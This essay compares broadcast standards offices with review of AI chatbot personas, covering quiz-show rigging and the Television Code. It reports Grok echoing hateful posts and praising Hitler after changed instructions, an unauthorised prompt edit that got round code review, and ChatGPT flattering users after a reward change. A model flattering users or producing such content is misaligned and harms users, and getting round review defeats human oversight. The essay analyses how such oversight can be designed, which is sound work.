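# Internal Content Review as a Check on Commercial AI Personas: Lessons from Broadcasters' Standards Offices

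## What a standards office is and what an AI persona is made of

A standards office is the unit of a broadcasting company that reviews programmes and advertisements before they air and can ask for changes. Most American networks call theirs "standards and practices". CBS called its office "program practices", and in the radio decades the usual name was "continuity acceptance", after the trade's word for scripted material. Writers and producers mostly call the staff "the censors", though they work for the network. They usually send script notes, which are written requests to cut, change or justify something. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Standards and Practices*, the office checks everything except news against the law, company policy, the facts and community standards.

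Like broadcasters, companies that sell AI chatbots put an invented voice into people's homes for money. A chatbot's persona is the character it presents to users: its name, tone, values, limits and way of relating to them. Employees design that character and can change it later, sometimes by adding one sentence. The companies could employ someone to review such changes before they take effect, as broadcasters did with their own material.

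### From a switch to a department

Broadcasters first controlled content with a switch. In the autumn of 1921, WJZ, Westinghouse's new station in Newark, was putting almost anyone on air who would make the trip. The historian Erik Barnouw recounts in *A Tower in Babel* that a visit from the actress Olga Petrova, a campaigner for birth control, made the staff nervous until she said she would only read Mother Goose rhymes. She read her own versions, in which the old woman in the shoe had so many children "because she didn't know what to do". Westinghouse executives already worried about what a "red" might say on air, and the station gave its engineer an emergency switch to cut to a phonograph, either on his own judgement or on a signal from the studio.

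The Conversation's *Jerry Springer and the history of that bleeping bleep sound* says the engineers drowned out Petrova herself. Barnouw, who relied on the recollections of the station's announcer, Thomas Cowan, says her rhyme was broadcast intact, and his account is probably safer to rely on.

More important for the history of review, the staff started looking over programme plans in advance after Petrova. The cast of *Tangerine*, a Broadway musical, was due to perform the whole show on a Sunday in November, so on the Saturday Cowan went to New York to explain that any lewd jokes would have to go. The producers took offence and the broadcast fell through. WJZ had moved from interrupting a performer to asking for cuts beforehand less than two months after its formal opening.

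NBC's continuity acceptance department started work on 1 October 1934, according to NBC Transmitter's *Know Your Company* (1939), a profile in the company's staff magazine. Its offices in New York, Chicago and Hollywood, and one designated reader at each station NBC ran, reviewed all material for sponsored programmes. In June 1939 the department cleared 1,636 network and local scripts and 417 spot announcements. In the early 1950s, the New York office had a staff of fourteen and there were smaller groups in five other cities, according to Radio Age's *They Keep the Standards High*. By then they reviewed films and scripts for both radio and television, sponsored or not.

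These dates contradict a common account, given by Perebinossoff in *Real-World Media Ethics*, that the networks created standards offices in the 1950s in response to the quiz show scandals, when producers were found to have rigged big-money contests. NBC had been reading scripts for a quarter of a century by the time of the scandals, and the trade magazine Broadcasting (1935) reported the new department within months of its start.

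The account is partly true. CBS set up its program practices department in the wake of the quiz investigations, according to Television Digest's *CBS Looks at '59* (1960). ABC created a post in reaction to the same scandals, which Alfred Schneider held for thirty years from 1960, according to Harvard Law School's *Two new books offer different views on what America watches*. By February 1960, an NBC vice president for "standards and practices" was issuing numbered directives, which Broadcasting printed in *New NBC policy on recorded shows, news* (1960).

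The new rules were about deception. CBS wanted each show to be "exactly what it purports to be", as quoted in Broadcasting's *No 'Live on Tape' at CBS-TV* (1959), and the two networks later disagreed over whether canned laughter needed a label. The scandals brought new names, senior posts and a new duty to police fakery, but the practice of reading scripts for taste, law and the comfort of sponsors predated them.

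The Museum of Broadcast Communications estimates that by 1985 a traditional network's standards department had at least 80 people, who reviewed each episode of every series twice, once as a script and once as it was recorded. Time's *Where Are the Censors?*, written in 1988 after the networks had cut these departments sharply, gives a similar peak of 75 to 80 people per network but dates it to the 1970s.

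### What the office was for

In 1939, NBC Transmitter gave both public and commercial reasons for the network's continuity acceptance department in a single sentence. The department was meant to serve the public interest through fairness to listeners, ethical business practice, wholesomeness and good taste. It would also build NBC a reputation that drew "the most desirable class of advertiser". The department worked with the Sales Department to check products, and NBC evidently saw no conflict in that.

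Later accounts include both purposes but put the commercial one first. Schneider told Harvard Law School's magazine that his job was "to see that we succeeded as a network", which meant programmes that an advertiser would support and that did not put a broadcasting licence at risk. The Museum of Broadcast Communications says the primary purpose had always been to hold an audience that the network could deliver to advertisers, hour after hour. The reviewers also read on behalf of affiliates, the local stations that carry a network's programmes. Each affiliate has its own licence and is answerable to its own town.

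An office with that purpose has little reason to refuse material outright. *Changing standards*, a thesis built on interviews with current and former network censors, finds two roles in the job, a watchdog over content and a liaison between the network and the groups it depended on. Advertising figures suggest how the two combined. In 1985 NBC rejected 0.2 percent of the commercials it reviewed and asked for more evidence on another 14 percent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Networks' role in keeping rein on ads*. In a typical year it sent 8 or 9 percent back for major revision. Programmes may have fared differently, but Stockton Helffrich, who ran the New York office in the 1950s, described the whole job similarly, telling Radio Age that his department helped producers say what they wanted in a way most people would accept.

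### The layers of a persona

A reviewer can read a television character's lines in a script, but no single document contains a chatbot's character. The chatbot's replies come from a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a text. It composes each reply afresh, a fragment at a time. Six layers shape what it produces. Different people control them, and they work at very different speeds.

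| Layer | Who can change it | How soon the change reaches users |
|---|---|---|
| Training and reward signals | The company's training staff | Usually weeks or months, when a new version of the model goes live |
| Behaviour specification | The staff who own the document | Only after new training makes use of it |
| System prompt | Any employee with editing rights; outside businesses, for products they build on the model | Minutes to hours |
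| Personality preset | The company writes or withdraws it; the user selects it | Seconds for a user's choice; as slow as training if the preset has its own |
| Memory | The product, automatically; the user, by correcting or deleting entries | The next conversation, or sooner |
| Tools | Product teams release them; users connect their accounts | On release, often in stages |

Training shapes the persona most deeply. After the model has learned from text, the company has it produce sample answers and scores them. The training process uses these scores, called the reward signal, to adjust the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Staff choose what to reward, but they do not write the resulting character, which can surprise them.

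*Where the goblins came from*, which OpenAI published in 2026, reports that the company's models had mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors, beginning with GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to training for "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's personality presets, where it had unknowingly given especially high rewards to metaphors with such creatures in them. According to figures in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of responses and 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, which makes such mentions nearly eighty times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. The remaining third reached people who had not chosen Nerdy, because a feedback loop in training had spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI withdrew the preset in March 2026 and removed the reward.

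Goblins are harmless, but the way they spread means that a reviewer who approved Nerdy as an optional style for a small group would have unknowingly approved a change to everyone's ChatGPT.

The behaviour specification is the company's written account of how its model should act. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its document a constitution. Of all the layers, the specification most resembles a network's code of standards and is the easiest for a reader to obtain. But a new sentence in the document doesn't change the product until staff train a model on it, and even then the model may follow it imperfectly.

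A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, in ordinary language, that the company places before every conversation and that the user usually does not see. The company can edit it without training the model again. Once someone changes the text and the company's servers start sending the new version, the next person to open a conversation talks to a slightly different character.

Plain-language instructions are easy to write but hard to calibrate, even when they concern a single small habit. In December 2026 users complained that ChatGPT no longer called them by name unless they asked it to. *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (Keverenge, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it had instructed an earlier model to use names less often and had overcorrected. OpenAI then rolled out a fix.

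Presets let users choose part of the persona's design. ChatGPT has had five settings for how it talks since December 2025, according to *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* (Komando, 2026). Each setting is a small decision by the company about what to offer, and users can combine them in many ways.

Memory puts the persona's design further outside any office's control. The product keeps notes about a user from earlier conversations and feeds them into later ones. After a few months, two people with the same model, prompt and preset can be talking to characters that differ noticeably in ways no employee wrote.

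Tools count as part of a persona's character because the way it relates to someone includes what it does for them unasked. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) for late August list scheduled tasks that start when a Gmail message arrives, and a browser that can work on websites where the user has signed in, pausing before actions that need approval. A breezy, confident tone carries different risks in someone's inbox than in a chat window.

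The layers are hard to tell apart from the outside. In *I tried ChatGPT after OpenAI's quiet GPT-5.5 update*, Barlow (2026) relied on ChatGPT's answers to test a background change meant to make it respond to what people mean and less literally to what they type. A user in that position can notice that the character has shifted, but would have to learn from people inside the company whether someone retrained the model or rewrote a paragraph of instructions.

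### A finished text and a disposition

The main difference between a script and a persona is that a script is a finished text, which one person can read in full before it airs, while a persona is a tendency to answer in certain ways. A persona produces new text in every conversation, most of it in reply to things no reviewer has thought of.

The contrast is not absolute. Scripts change in rehearsal and actors add things, which is why the censors interviewed for *Changing standards* described five stages of involvement, from before the script existed to a review of the finished tape. Part of a persona, chiefly the system prompt, is also text that anyone with access can read from start to finish. But users see only what the model does with that text, and an instruction to use names less often can look entirely reasonable on the page without showing how the model will apply it.

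A network reviewer who approved a taped episode was approving exactly what every household would get. Someone who approves an AI persona is approving a prediction of what it will say. In this respect, the closest parallel in broadcasting history is Petrova at WJZ, a performer with known opinions and an agreed subject whose actual words nobody had seen. The station responded by obtaining material in advance, and continuity acceptance depends on that material existing before the broadcast. A company can collect as many samples of a persona's output as it likes, but it can never review everything the persona will say.

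NBC paid its reviewers partly because clean programmes attracted better advertisers, so a note that annoyed one producer could still be good for the network's business. Advertisers and affiliates heard an offensive broadcast along with everybody else and could complain the next morning. Conversations with a persona happen in private, and the fault in them may be something the user enjoys, such as being told that a poor plan is brilliant. The commercial reasoning that kept standards offices in business for decades may therefore apply only in part to personas, or may even weigh against having reviewers. It is unclear whether a unit inside a company can check what that company wants to sell.

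## Which scripts and prompt edits reach the reviewer

A reviewer can object only to material that somebody has submitted. Coverage, the share of a company's output that is reviewed before release, therefore limits what even an excellent reviewer can do. Coverage is easy to overestimate because a company can submit every document its rules mention and still leave out the material that determines the result. American television networks had this problem with their quiz shows in the 1950s, and xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, had it in 2025.

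### What the standards office did not see

Officially, the networks reviewed everything except news. No rule could ensure that live speech was reviewed in advance, because a reader who had approved a script still heard any ad lib at the same moment as everyone else.

Programmes controlled by outsiders were a larger problem. In the early 1950s a single company often sponsored a whole show and could easily influence its content, according to Macmillan's *Controlling Content*, a textbook chapter. The networks disliked this, and rising costs helped them end it. An hour-long show that cost its sponsor about $35,000 in 1952 cost $90,000 by the end of the decade. The historian William Boddy describes in *Fifties Television* how the networks were by then licensing programmes themselves and selling slots in them to many advertisers. Quiz shows were an exception. They needed only one set and no professional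 actors, so a single sponsor could again afford to license a whole programme.

Outside companies known as packagers made many of these shows. The sponsor's advertising agency dealt with the network, the network sold the time, and local stations transmitted the result. Attorney General William Rogers reviewed the scandal for President Eisenhower in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deceptive Practices in Broadcasting Media* (1959). He noted that the law held the local station, not the network, responsible for everything it aired. Yet sponsors, agencies and networks decided much of the programming without consulting the station's owner. NBC's readers saw sponsors' scripts, but a script is only part of a programme, and the people responsible for the quiz shows were far removed from the producers who prepared them.

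### How producers rigged the quizzes

By the 1958–59 season the networks carried twenty-four quiz shows, which Boddy values at about $100 million in airtime and talent. Their appeal depended on the contest looking honest. On *Twenty-One*, two contestants stood in soundproof booths and raced to 21 points, choosing the difficulty of each question on a scale from one point to eleven. On some other programmes a bank vice president, flanked by guards, handed over questions that had supposedly come from a vault.

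The U.S. Department of Justice found two methods of cheating in the testimony. Some producers gave contestants the questions and answers, told them how many points to play for, and rehearsed their pauses and brow-patting. Others interviewed contestants at length before the show to learn what they knew, then wrote questions that would keep popular players on air or remove dull ones. Contestants controlled in this second way might not have known it. The bank vault was for show, because producers chose a question for a particular contestant before taking it there.

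Herbert Stempel, the champion of *Twenty-One* in autumn 1956, described the first method in detail in testimony reprinted in History Matters' *A Sop to the Public at Large*. The night before his first appearance, the producer, Dan Enright, came to his home, ran through a set of questions and asked, "How would you like to win $25,000?" Enright then went through his wardrobe and chose a badly fitting suit and a shirt with a frayed collar, since Stempel was to play a penniless former soldier working his way through college. For eight weeks they met every Tuesday for instructions and every Wednesday for a dress rehearsal. Stempel found the answers easy to remember but had more trouble with the stage directions, which Enright strictly enforced. In December, Enright told him to lose to Charles Van Doren and to miss a question about *Marty*, a film he had seen three times.

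Stempel also said that his banter with the host was typed out for him on a "continuity card". So part of the show was scripted, and a network reader could have read all of that script without finding anything to cut. The fraud took place in the Tuesday meetings, which no producer would have submitted for review.

Sponsors told producers they wanted large audiences. The Los Angeles Times' *A Fascinating Documentary on the ‘50s Quiz Show Scandals* describes a documentary in which Enright dated the decision to rig *Twenty-One* to a warning from its sponsor, Geritol, never to repeat the dullness of the first episode. Revlon, the cosmetics company that sponsored *The $64,000 Question*, met weekly with the producers and the advertising agency to go over charts showing ratings beside contestants' names. Its contract gave it very little say in production, but George Abrams, its former vice president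 for advertising, testified that the people at those meetings told the producers what they wanted done with many of the contestants. He believed this pressure had led the producers to rig the show. Revlon's net sales rose from $33.6 million in 1954, the year before the programme began, to $110.4 million in 1958.

Macmillan's *Staining TV's Reputation* goes further and says sponsors pressed television executives to give their favourites the answers. Abrams's testimony supports the weaker claim that the sponsor made clear who should stay and left the method to the producers. That arrangement is harder to review because the instruction to cheat may never have existed in a form a reviewer could ask to see.

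### What the networks said they knew

In December 1956, a contestant complained about *The Big Surprise* to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. Stempel took his story to the New York Post in February 1957, but the paper feared a libel suit and did not print it. Time and Look published doubts about the shows that year. In the summer of 1958, a contestant on CBS's *Dotto* sent an affidavit to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses stations. The FCC wrote to the network, accepted its assurances and did not investigate further.

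A New York grand jury took up the matter that September. The prosecutor later estimated that only 50 of the 150 witnesses had told the truth, according to Boddy. Howard Felsher, the producer of *Tic Tac Dough*, eventually admitted that about 75 percent of the performances on his show in 1958 were fixed, and that he had urged 25 to 30 people to lie to the grand jury, as Television Digest (1959) reported.

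House subcommittee hearings in the autumn of 1959 proved that the rigging was widespread, and Van Doren confessed on 2 November, but the hearings did not establish how much the heads of the networks had known. Robert Kintner, NBC's president, testified that the network had been "merely taken by a small group of deceitful people". Frank Stanton, the head of CBS, said he had been unaware of any irregularity until 8 August 1958. When the subcommittee's counsel pressed him, he allowed that he might have had an inkling, but called an inkling "a long way from something on which you can take affirmative action", according to Time's *The Ultimate Responsibility*. Stanton had accepted his own television staff's word that the shows were honest, while NBC had accepted the producers' word.

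Time was hardly neutral here, since its own 1957 article was among the warnings that both men denied reading. Stanton pointed out that the magazine's management also held the licences of four affiliated stations, which kept carrying the programmes after the article appeared.

The executives may not have known, though their ignorance would have been convenient. Robert Foreman, a senior advertising man, testified that anyone with enough experience in television should have known about some kind of control. The deceitful outsiders were also, to some extent, the networks' colleagues and suppliers, since CBS had made Louis Cowan, a quiz show producer, the head of its television network, and NBC had announced that it was buying four quiz shows from Enright and his partner for $4.8 million. In December 1959 NBC told the subcommittee that it could find no internal messages about any action it had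 taken when it first learned of Stempel's charges, according to Broadcasting's *Oversight group gets NBC's quiz papers*. People may have dealt with the matter by telephone, but the simpler explanation is that nobody did very much.

### Policing the process or dropping the shows

CBS and NBC drew opposite conclusions about what review could cover. Stanton took big-money quizzes off CBS, arguing that the danger of fraud would remain too great however carefully the network policed them. Kintner kept NBC's quizzes, but he had producers and contestants sign affidavits that they were not cheating and set up a team of investigators that included former FBI agents.

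The affidavits were probably the weaker of NBC's measures. The FTC had closed its case on *The Big Surprise* in 1958 after the executive producer swore that the charges were false and the programme had gone off the air. An affidavit is another document from the producer, and a dishonest producer can submit a false one. The investigators looked at what people on the shows were doing and discovered that two employees of *Treasure Hunt* were taking kickbacks from contestants, which no script would have revealed.

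The broadcasters' trade association also amended its Television Code to require that contests be genuine, though the only penalty for a station was losing the code's seal. Rogers thought little of this measure and suggested that the FCC require stations to take steps to ensure that producers ran contests under conditions that reasonably guaranteed honesty. Under his proposal, stations would have had to check how a programme was made as well as the programme itself.

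### Three changes to Grok

The Grok case begins with a prompt, which is about the closest thing an AI company has to a script. Grok belongs to Elon Musk's xAI, which has since become part of SpaceX and now operates as SpaceXSI, according to SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026). Grok has its own app and website, and it also replies to people who tag it in posts on X, Musk's social network. Those replies are public, so outsiders quickly noticed when Grok's character changed.

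In February 2025 users found that Grok's system prompt, which xAI left open for them to see, contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports cofounder Igor Babuschkin's explanation that an employee who had recently come from OpenAI made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", believing it would help. xAI reverted the change once people pointed it out, and Babuschkin thought this showed that the system was working as it should.

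He was right in one sense, since openness brought the edit to light, but it was customers who caught it, and only after release. It is unclear from Babuschkin's account whether any rule required the employee to ask.

By May xAI did have such a rule. On 14 May, at about 3:15 in the morning Pacific time, someone changed the prompt of the version of Grok that replies on X. For hours afterwards it brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, among them one about a baseball player's salary and another about how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI's statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, called the edit unauthorised and admitted that it had got round the company's existing code review for prompt changes. xAI did not name the person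 or explain how it happened. It restored the earlier prompt and promised three things:

- to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change;
- to add checks so that "xAI employees can't modify the prompt without review";
- to set up a monitoring team, on duty 24 hours a day, for bad answers that automated systems missed.

The third incident was much worse. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI edited the published prompt, telling Grok to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The Verge reported the new wording on 7 July, according to the chronology in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler in replies on X, recommended him as the man to deal with people with Jewish surnames, and called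 itself "MechaHitler". xAI suspended Grok's replies that evening.

xAI attributed the posts to something else. According to the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July to code that ran upstream of the chatbot had brought back a set of retired instructions. They stayed live for 16 hours. The company removed lines and reran the system to find out which ones did the damage. It blamed three, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and another that told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. Together they had led Grok to echo hateful posts in the same thread in order to be engaging. xAI apologised, deleted the old code, restructured the system and said it would publish the new prompt.

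This time the company attributed the problem to an ordinary update, not a rogue employee. It may well have identified the right lines, since it could run tests that outsiders could not. But the prompt edit published that weekend gave similar instructions, and nobody outside xAI can say how much it contributed. If it did contribute, review coverage was only part of the problem, because anyone at the company or online could have read the edit before the posts began.

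Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the retired line about offending people and didn't find it. xAI copied prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison urged it to automate the copying. For 16 hours, then, the published instructions differed from the ones Grok was following.

### What became of the promises

Outsiders can check only the first of xAI's three promises with any confidence, and the company kept it for about six months. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025), part of the nonprofit's assessment of AI companies, found that xAI regularly released its full prompts. It found no such openness at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, so xAI was ahead of most of its competitors on this measure.

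The company then stopped updating its published prompts. In late September 2026 its GitHub page, under the name SpaceXAI, gave 18 November 2025 as the date of the last change, although the company had updated several other projects there that August and September. SourcePulse, a site that tracks software projects, had already marked the prompts as inactive in the spring in its *grok-prompts* listing. Meanwhile the company kept releasing new models, including Grok 4.7 in September (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). Grok 4.7 could conceivably run on instructions from the previous autumn, but more likely the company changed the prompts and no longer posts them, at least where it had promised to.

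The added checks are harder to assess. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), sixteen members of Congress asked xAI to explain by 11 August which checks it had introduced after May and whether it had followed a different process for the July update. No public reply has come to light. xAI could have kept its promise and still published the July posts, because the promise concerned employees who edit the prompt, and other code caused the posts.

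xAI said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating at once, but the update stayed live until mid-afternoon. Either nobody on duty had the authority to switch Grok off quickly, or the monitoring team was not yet working as xAI had described it.

Later reports about xAI are discouraging but indirect. Nolan (2026) reported that Jimmy Ba, the cofounder who led research and safety, left in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), former engineer Devin Kim alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders. Neither report shows whether anyone monitors Grok's answers around the clock.

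### Changes that a prompt rule misses

A company could respond by enforcing its prompt rule more strictly. That would help with cases like those of February and May but not with July, where the first difficulty is deciding what counts as "the prompt".

The files xAI published are templates, which software fills in before each conversation. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025) reposts a version from May 2025 with a Chinese translation. That version includes sentences about Grok's memory that appear only if a setting elsewhere in the system is on. A reviewer who approves the template has seen those sentences but doesn't know which users will get them.

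Other code can decide which model receives the prompt. Musk said in October 2026 that Grok Bot, one of the company's products, would use models from other firms, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). Models can behave quite differently under identical instructions, so switching models may alter the persona even if the prompt stays the same.

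Whether a change reaches the reviewer may also depend on who wrote it. xAI's promise in May mentioned employees, but AI agents now write much software. On Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, Grok was writing a growing share of the edits by December 2025, according to an analysis described by Lawfare. In the early months, a typical suggestion got a decision in about three minutes. Around 24 April 2026, the number of logged decisions, both acceptances and rejections, fell to almost nothing. Encyclopedia entries are not personas, but an agent with permission to edit a prompt could propose changes just as fast, and a rule written for employees might not apply to it.

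The table takes a rule that says "nobody may change the prompt without review" and applies it to six kinds of change.

| Change to the persona | Does the rule cover it? | What the reviewer would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit, as in February and May 2025 | Yes, provided that nobody can make the edit live without approval | How the model will apply the new words |
| Personality preset | Partly: the rule covers its written instructions if the company counts them as a prompt | Any special training behind the preset, as with ChatGPT's "Nerdy" |
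| Reward signal | No | The whole change, as with OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made ChatGPT flatter its users |
| Memory feature | Partly: the rule covers fixed sentences about memory | The setting that turns memory on, and the notes the product keeps on each user |
| Change in surrounding code, as in July 2025 | No, unless "the prompt" means the complete text that the model receives | Retired instructions that come back, or a switch to another model |
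| Change written by an AI agent | Only if the agent edits the prompt and "nobody" includes software | Anything the agent changes outside the prompt |

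## The written rules and whose values they carried

A reviewer who wants a character changed needs better grounds than personal dislike. Broadcasters wrote their standards down, first network by network and then, in the early 1950s, for the whole industry. AI companies now have behaviour specifications and more detailed guides for the people who train and test their models. In both industries, reviewers have had to apply general phrases to particular characters, and the wording has usually left plenty of room for judgment.

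### What the Television Code asked of characters

The television industry's trade association issued a common rulebook, the Television Code, in December 1951. The code took effect on 1 March 1952, and the association abandoned it in 1983 under legal pressure. History Matters' *The Shadow of Incipient Censorship* dates the code's adoption to 1952, although the association was already on a second printing that January. Time noted that the industry had drawn up its rules "before the government got around to it".

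The preamble to the National Association of Radio and Television Broadcasters' *The Television Code* (1952) compares television's relationship with its viewers to the one "between guest and host", because people watch at home. The rules for fiction follow from that comparison. The rule on divorce reads, "Divorce is not treated casually nor justified as a solution for marital problems." Criminality was to be "presented as undesirable and unsympathetic", and police officers were to appear "with respect and dignity". Programmes on air when children might be watching had to reflect respect for parents and for "the constituted authorities of the American community". If they showed violence or illicit sex, they also had to show the resulting punishment.

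Most of these rules were about how a story presented behavior. A couple could divorce on screen as long as the story did not suggest that they were right to, and a thief could steal as long as viewers did not come to like him. A reviewer had to read to the end to judge whether the story presented the behavior favorably, because looking for forbidden words could not settle this.

The association's review board also kept an up-to-date list of forbidden words, and this part of the job was easy. According to Time, a writer could not call a woman a "bat" or a man a "tom cat", and could use "nuts" only to mean crazy. Jokes about travelling salesmen and farmers' daughters were also forbidden.

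Two other rules matter for what came later. The Code held that "sex crimes and abnormalities" were "generally unacceptable as program material" but did not define an abnormality. American psychiatrists' first diagnostic manual, published in 1952, classed homosexuality as a disorder, so few people at a network would have needed the word explained. Under the rule on race, broadcasters were not to show "racial or nationality types" in a way that ridiculed them. This rule appears in a section on decency in production, between one about indecent camera angles and one about places associated with "sexual sin". The drafters evidently thought of racial insult as a kind of bad taste, and their programme standards did not require broadcasters to include people of any particular race.

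The National Association of Broadcasters revised the Code often, and *The Television Code* (1975) was the eighteenth edition. Anderson, in a 1965 thesis, counted eight changes since 1952 and found that most of them responded to criticism from the government or the public. The rules therefore moved towards the views of those who had recently complained effectively. Formal punishment played little part. A 1955 Senate report, reprinted in the Center for History and New Media's *Domesticating Television in the 1950s*, records that nobody had yet filed charges against a station before the association's board, because subscribing stations had acted on every suggestion immediately. This may show that the stations complied well, or that the suggestions were mild.

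The networks also had their own guides. NBC's dated from 1934, and its parent company boasted in Radio Age that the guide had set the pattern for the industry's. The day-to-day questions under it were small and hard to settle by rule, such as whether a flour company could use the flag as a cake decoration, or whether a comedian could play George Washington for a laugh, given that an actor was allowed to play him.

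### Helffrich's decisions at NBC

Stockton Helffrich, NBC's head of continuity acceptance, wrote regular reports on his department's decisions, and the historian Robert Pondillo based his book *America's First Network TV Censor* on them. According to the bookseller Books Express's summary of the book, Helffrich's personal history and social class influenced how he saw the job, and he tended to ignore some taboos while embracing others.

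Many of Helffrich's decisions appear in a magazine profile by Gross (1957), which NBC's parent company reprinted. Some apply the Code almost word for word. The Code warned against showing criminal techniques in enough detail to invite imitation, and Helffrich kept one film of *Fabian of Scotland Yard* off the air because it explained a supposedly perfect crime too well.

Other decisions depended on context. Nobody had been allowed to say "damn" on television until Robert Montgomery, who was producing *The Great Gatsby*, asked to keep it in a line at the climax. Helffrich agreed after some thought, and the word aired a few dozen times in the following years. His working rule was that Montgomery could use it but the comedian Sid Caesar could not, because swearing might strengthen a drama but was merely flippant in a sketch.

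Helffrich sometimes went directly against the text of the Code. *Dodsworth*, adapted from Sinclair Lewis's novel, presents divorce as one solution to an unhappy marriage, which is very nearly what the Code forbade. NBC expected protests and showed it anyway, and Helffrich was proud of the decision. The rule had not changed, but he thought the audience had, and he told Gross that it was mature and "getting more so all the time".

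Most of his evidence about the public came from its letters. After one mother objected to low-cut gowns, he set about covering up NBC's female performers. Another begged that not every fool on television be called Melvin, and he sent a directive about the name to all the network's producers and directors. He knew that the people who write to a network are an unrepresentative sample of its viewers. One morning he opened two letters about the same Perry Como show, one praising its wholesome variety and the other calling it unfit for children.

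Trades also wrote in to complain: cigar makers about a murder by cigar smoke, florists about a widow's "Please omit flowers", and warehouse owners about killers who met in warehouses. According to the profile in Radio Age, the dentists were the ones who got their way. They argued that a patient shouting "ouch" on television kept thousands of people from treatment they needed, and Helffrich ordered that patients smile in the dentist's chair. The dentists at least had an argument about harm to the public, whereas the florists were concerned for their trade. But no written rule protected dentistry, and writers had no way to know about the new unwritten one until they received a script note.

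Helffrich's favourite cause was mental illness. The Code called only for care not to ridicule people with "physical or mental afflictions", and he stretched this into a campaign against clichés about madness. The US Review of Books' *America's First TV Censor* praises him for it and for recommending racially integrated programmes well ahead of other networks. It also quotes his belief that almost anything was acceptable if people said or did it "with good and honest intent". That principle is attractive when a well-read reviewer with liberal sympathies applies it, but a reviewer with other values could have used it to justify quite different cuts.

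### A rule against ridicule

Review did remove racist material. Helffrich's staff edited the old *Our Gang* comedies to remove racial prejudice, and he worked to give television's gangsters names of varied or untraceable origin so that they were not all Italian. In 1957 the networks began cutting words such as "massa" and "darkey" from Stephen Foster's songs. *Blacks and White TV*, by the historian MacDonald, quotes the reply of Georgia's governor, Marvin Griffin: "Have you ever heard of a bigger pack of foolishness?" Griffin's predecessor, Herman Talmadge, had threatened a boycott of sponsors in 1952 over programmes that showed black and white children dancing together. The networks cut some slurs even though doing so could cost them money.

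The same rule did not keep the most disputed programme of the period off the air. CBS began broadcasting *The Amos 'n' Andy Show* in June 1951, while the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) was in federal court trying to stop it. The NAACP objected that every character was "either a clown or a crook", and that the show portrayed doctors as quacks and lawyers as cowards. The show was still in its first season when the Code's ban on racial ridicule took effect, and it finished that season as the thirteenth most popular programme in the country. CBS stopped making it in 1953 but kept selling the episodes to local stations until 1966.

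Black opinion was divided. The Pittsburgh Courier, an influential black newspaper, welcomed the steady work for black actors, and the cast attacked the NAACP's campaign as ill-informed. A reviewer could have found some support for either view. Whether a comedy ridicules a race or merely has comic characters is a matter of judgement, and CBS had a lot of money at stake, which gave it a reason to judge leniently.

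Helffrich's own judgement had gaps. He was proud of passing the African travel films of Martin and Osa Johnson, which showed naked villagers, and Gross presents this as a sign that he was modern. MacDonald points out that no station or network of the time would have considered showing a white woman that way. He adds that in one scene Martin Johnson called baboons smarter than some of the "savages" he had met. NBC may not have broadcast that scene. Still, Helffrich seems to have judged the films on their nudity and missed the kind of insult he was cutting from *Our Gang*.

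A broadcaster could also avoid ridiculing people by leaving them out. In late 1954 the Coordinating Council for Negro Performers accused the industry of virtually eliminating black people from television. One of its examples was NBC's annual Christmas opera, *Amahl and the Night Visitors*, which had no black performers even though one of the Three Wise Men is traditionally Ethiopian. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Window Dressing on the Set* (1977) also found that minorities had rarely appeared in the 1950s. MacDonald's long list of black singers, athletes and quiz contestants suggests that this was truer of drama than of variety shows, where black guests were common. A reviewer who checks scripts one at a time for offensive material won't notice that a group is missing from all of them.

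### Characters and opinions kept off the air

According to Pondillo's research, Helffrich followed a policy of "careful avoidance" of homosexual themes. Network dramas could include gay characters only from the 1970s, and with restrictions. ABC showed *That Certain Summer* in 1972, and Publishers Weekly's *The Gatekeeper* lists it among the firsts in Alfred Schneider's memoir of his years as ABC's censor. In the film, a father tells his son that he is gay. The film is sympathetic to him, but he also says that he would not have chosen to be gay.

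Kathryn Montgomery's *Target: Prime Time* (1989), a history of advocacy groups and television, describes how gay activists occupied ABC's offices in 1973 over an episode of the medical drama *Marcus Welby, M.D.* Within a few years, activists were reading scripts for the networks as consultants. Outsiders had gained some influence over how reviewers applied the rules, but the arrangement favoured groups that were organised and willing to deal with a standards office on its own terms.

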